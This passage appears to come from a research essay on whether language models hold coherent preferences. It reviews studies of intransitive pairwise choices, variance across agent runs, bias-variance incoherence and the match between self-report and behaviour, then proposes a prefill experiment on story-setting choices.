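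*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for this kind of pattern in seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair within four sets of 50: jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. The researchers used four wordings and showed each pair in both orders. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

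Their main test used a stricter condition than the absence of circles. If a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as either:

$$P(A \text{ over } C) \ge \max\big[P(A \text{ over } B),\; P(B \text{ over } C)\big]$$

Nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition by more than chance would explain. The violations remained significant when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

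Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single ranking with noise can explain the answers, because their condition assumes that every option is equally noisy. The fitted model in *Utility Engineering* gives each option its own variance. Extra noise on C would pull all comparisons with C towards 50–50, which can break the condition even if the preferences don't form a circle. A true circle, as with the athlete, the executive and the old woman, would rule out that model too, but that example is one triple out of 19,600.

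The researchers then fitted a mixture that draws one of up to five rankings for each comparison. It predicted new pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9 equally common rankings. Gemma 4 31B needed one on the dilemmas but 3.1 on jokes.

Having several rankings doesn't necessarily mean a model has several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also needed about three rankings for city populations. Denver, the 19th largest US city, came third in two of them and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and something similar could explain some of the moral rankings. The mixture also draws a new ranking for each comparison, so its success doesn't show that a run keeps the ranking it starts with.

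Pooling can hide incoherence as well as create it. Suppose that in half the runs the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other half it has the reverse preferences. The preferences in every run form a cycle, but the pooled answers are split 50–50 on each pair, so a utility function that gives A, B and C equal value fits them perfectly. The low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* is therefore evidence about the pooled answers, but only weak evidence about whether individual runs are coherent.

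### How much runs of the same task differ

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models as agents on 200 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Each agent could search for documents, open one or give an answer. It attempted each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total.

| Model | Different action sequences in ten runs | Questions on which runs diverged by step 2 | Correct answers |
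|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 4–6% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 4–6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | about 15% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 50.5% | 73.7% |

Gemini's figure for early divergence can be calculated from the four-model average of 18.8%. The figures for Claude may be too low. On half of the questions, Mehta also measured how often two runs matched at each step, and Claude's runs matched 74% of the time at step 2. They would have matched much more often if they had diverged on only 6% of all the questions, so the two measures probably count matching actions differently.

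Llama's accuracy was 71.7% on questions where its runs diverged early and 85.8% where they diverged late. Difficulty could explain this gap, since a hard question makes an agent more likely both to try different searches and to fail. Agreement at step 2 also poorly predicted whether a model's most common answer was right, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.60.

Llama's runs also varied for reasons other than sampling. In a smaller test at temperature zero, it still followed an average of 2.3 different sequences in five runs. The documents stayed the same throughout, so they didn't add to the variation. Hydari and Iqbal point out that outside such a test, a webpage can change or a database can time out even when the random numbers are fixed.

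Different actions also don't imply different preferences, because two different searches can lead to the same article. Runs often made the same mistakes, and taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. The weights and the prompt explain recurring errors better than chance in sampling does.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. Suppose a coding agent's solution passes a test in 70% of runs, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is 0.3. The average result falls 0.3 short of a perfect score, so the squared bias is 0.09, and the remaining 0.21 is variance. The researchers' measure of incoherence is the random share of the error:

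$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}} = \frac{0.21}{0.30} = 0.7$$

The experiments generally used at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. On science questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice safety questions, the random share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain part of this rise. But longer runs also had a larger random share than shorter runs on the same question or task, although their accuracy was similar.

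Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

The measure used by Hägele and colleagues can't establish their inference that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it probably won't be pursuing any stable goal. If one run tries only to maximise profits and the next tries only to minimise emissions, the difference between them counts as variance, even though each run has a stable goal. A reliable model can also have high incoherence, which is the share of its error that comes from variance. An agent that passes a test in 90% of runs has an incoherence of 0.9 on that test, while one that passes in 10% has an incoherence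 of 0.1.

### Measuring the same run twice

Researchers have to measure a run more than once to find out whether it is coherent. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for a specific task, then had them do the task in the same conversation or a separate one. The table shows the correlation between what the models reported and what they did, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

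| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing and revising confidence honestly | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Resisting or following a group's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The negative figures mean that models gave more stereotyped answers when they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. That relationship was just as strong across conversations as within them, so it seems to come from the weights and the prompt. Models' intentions to follow a group matched their behavior within a conversation, but not across conversations. Overall, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations.

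The models' reports about following a group were fairly stable between the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). Something in the shared text must therefore have changed the behaviour, but it may not have been the models' own answers. The questions described a policy, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. To isolate the effect of the answers, a researcher would have to vary them while keeping the questions the same.

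### An experiment to separate the views

A researcher could do this with the choice of setting for a short story. They would first ask a model about many pairs of settings and keep the pairs it chooses between almost evenly, such as a lighthouse and a railway station. Every measuring question adds text to a run, so the researcher should ask each one in a copy of the run and then discard the copy. Copies also solve the problem of runs with too few choices, because the researcher can ask hundreds of questions at the same point in a run.

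The researcher then assigns the first choice at random, starting the model's answer with "lighthouse" in half the copies and "station" in the rest. If a model doesn't allow prefill, the researcher could instead tell it which setting to use, but it might then treat the choice as the user's. Later, the researcher asks which setting the model would prefer for an unrelated story, where switching would take no extra work. The effect of the first choice is the difference between the two groups in the log-odds of choosing the lighthouse over the station.

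The researcher measures this effect when the choice is shown as the model's own, credited to another model, attributed to a coin, or hidden. If the researcher hid the choice immediately, the text would be identical in both groups, so any difference between them would reveal a fault in the experiment. Instead, after choosing, the model writes a few lines about the main character without naming the setting, and the researcher then hides the choice but keeps those lines.

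The predictions below assume that another model's choice carries no useful information. The last row again covers only the simplest no-agent mechanism.

| View | Shown as the model's own | Hidden, with later lines kept | Credited to another model | Attributed to a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-utility | No shift, or a small one for consistency | No shift | No shift | No shift |
| Random-draw | A shift | A shift if the lines suggest a character who would like the setting | Little or no shift | Little or no shift |
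| Chain | A shift | A shift if the choice influenced the lines | A weaker shift, or none | A shift, if following a coin also changes the chooser |
| No-agent | A shift | No shift | The same shift as for its own choice | The same shift as for its own choice |

Asking about related settings, such as a harbour or a tram depot, would help to distinguish a change in preference from repetition. A model that had come to prefer the sea should also lean towards the harbour, but one that was only repeating a word should not.

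The same data could show whether one utility function can cover all runs with the same weights and prompt, a single run, or only part of a run. If utilities fitted to all the runs predict a run's later choices as well as utilities fitted to its own earlier choices, one function is enough for all of them. If the run's own utilities predict better, each run needs its own function. If they predict better for the next few choices but not for later ones, one function covers only part of a run.

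Detecting small effects would require many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% in the later choice, the researcher would need about 390 runs in each group. They should also use many pairs of settings, since results from even a thousand runs about lighthouses might not apply to other settings.

Prefill awareness could spoil the experiment. If the model treats the planted lighthouse as someone else's choice, the condition that presents the choice as the model's own effectively repeats the one that credits it to someone else. The shift would shrink, and the result would look like evidence for fixed utilities even if the random-draw or chain view were correct.

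Discarding the runs in which the model notices the prefill could make the results less reliable. If models notice a prefill more often when it contains an option they were unlikely to choose, the remaining runs will tend to be ones where the planted setting matched an existing leaning. The later preference would then tend to agree with the first choice even if that choice had changed nothing. Chen and Risen raised this objection to the free-choice experiments.

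The best protection is to plant a single token that the model would have sampled about half the time. The text and the model's probabilities for everything that follows are then the same as after a real draw. The model may still deny having chosen the lighthouse, but it would deny a real choice just as often. With a reasoning model, the researcher should also use only runs in which the reasoning left both settings open. Otherwise, the researcher may plant the lighthouse after the model has argued for the station.
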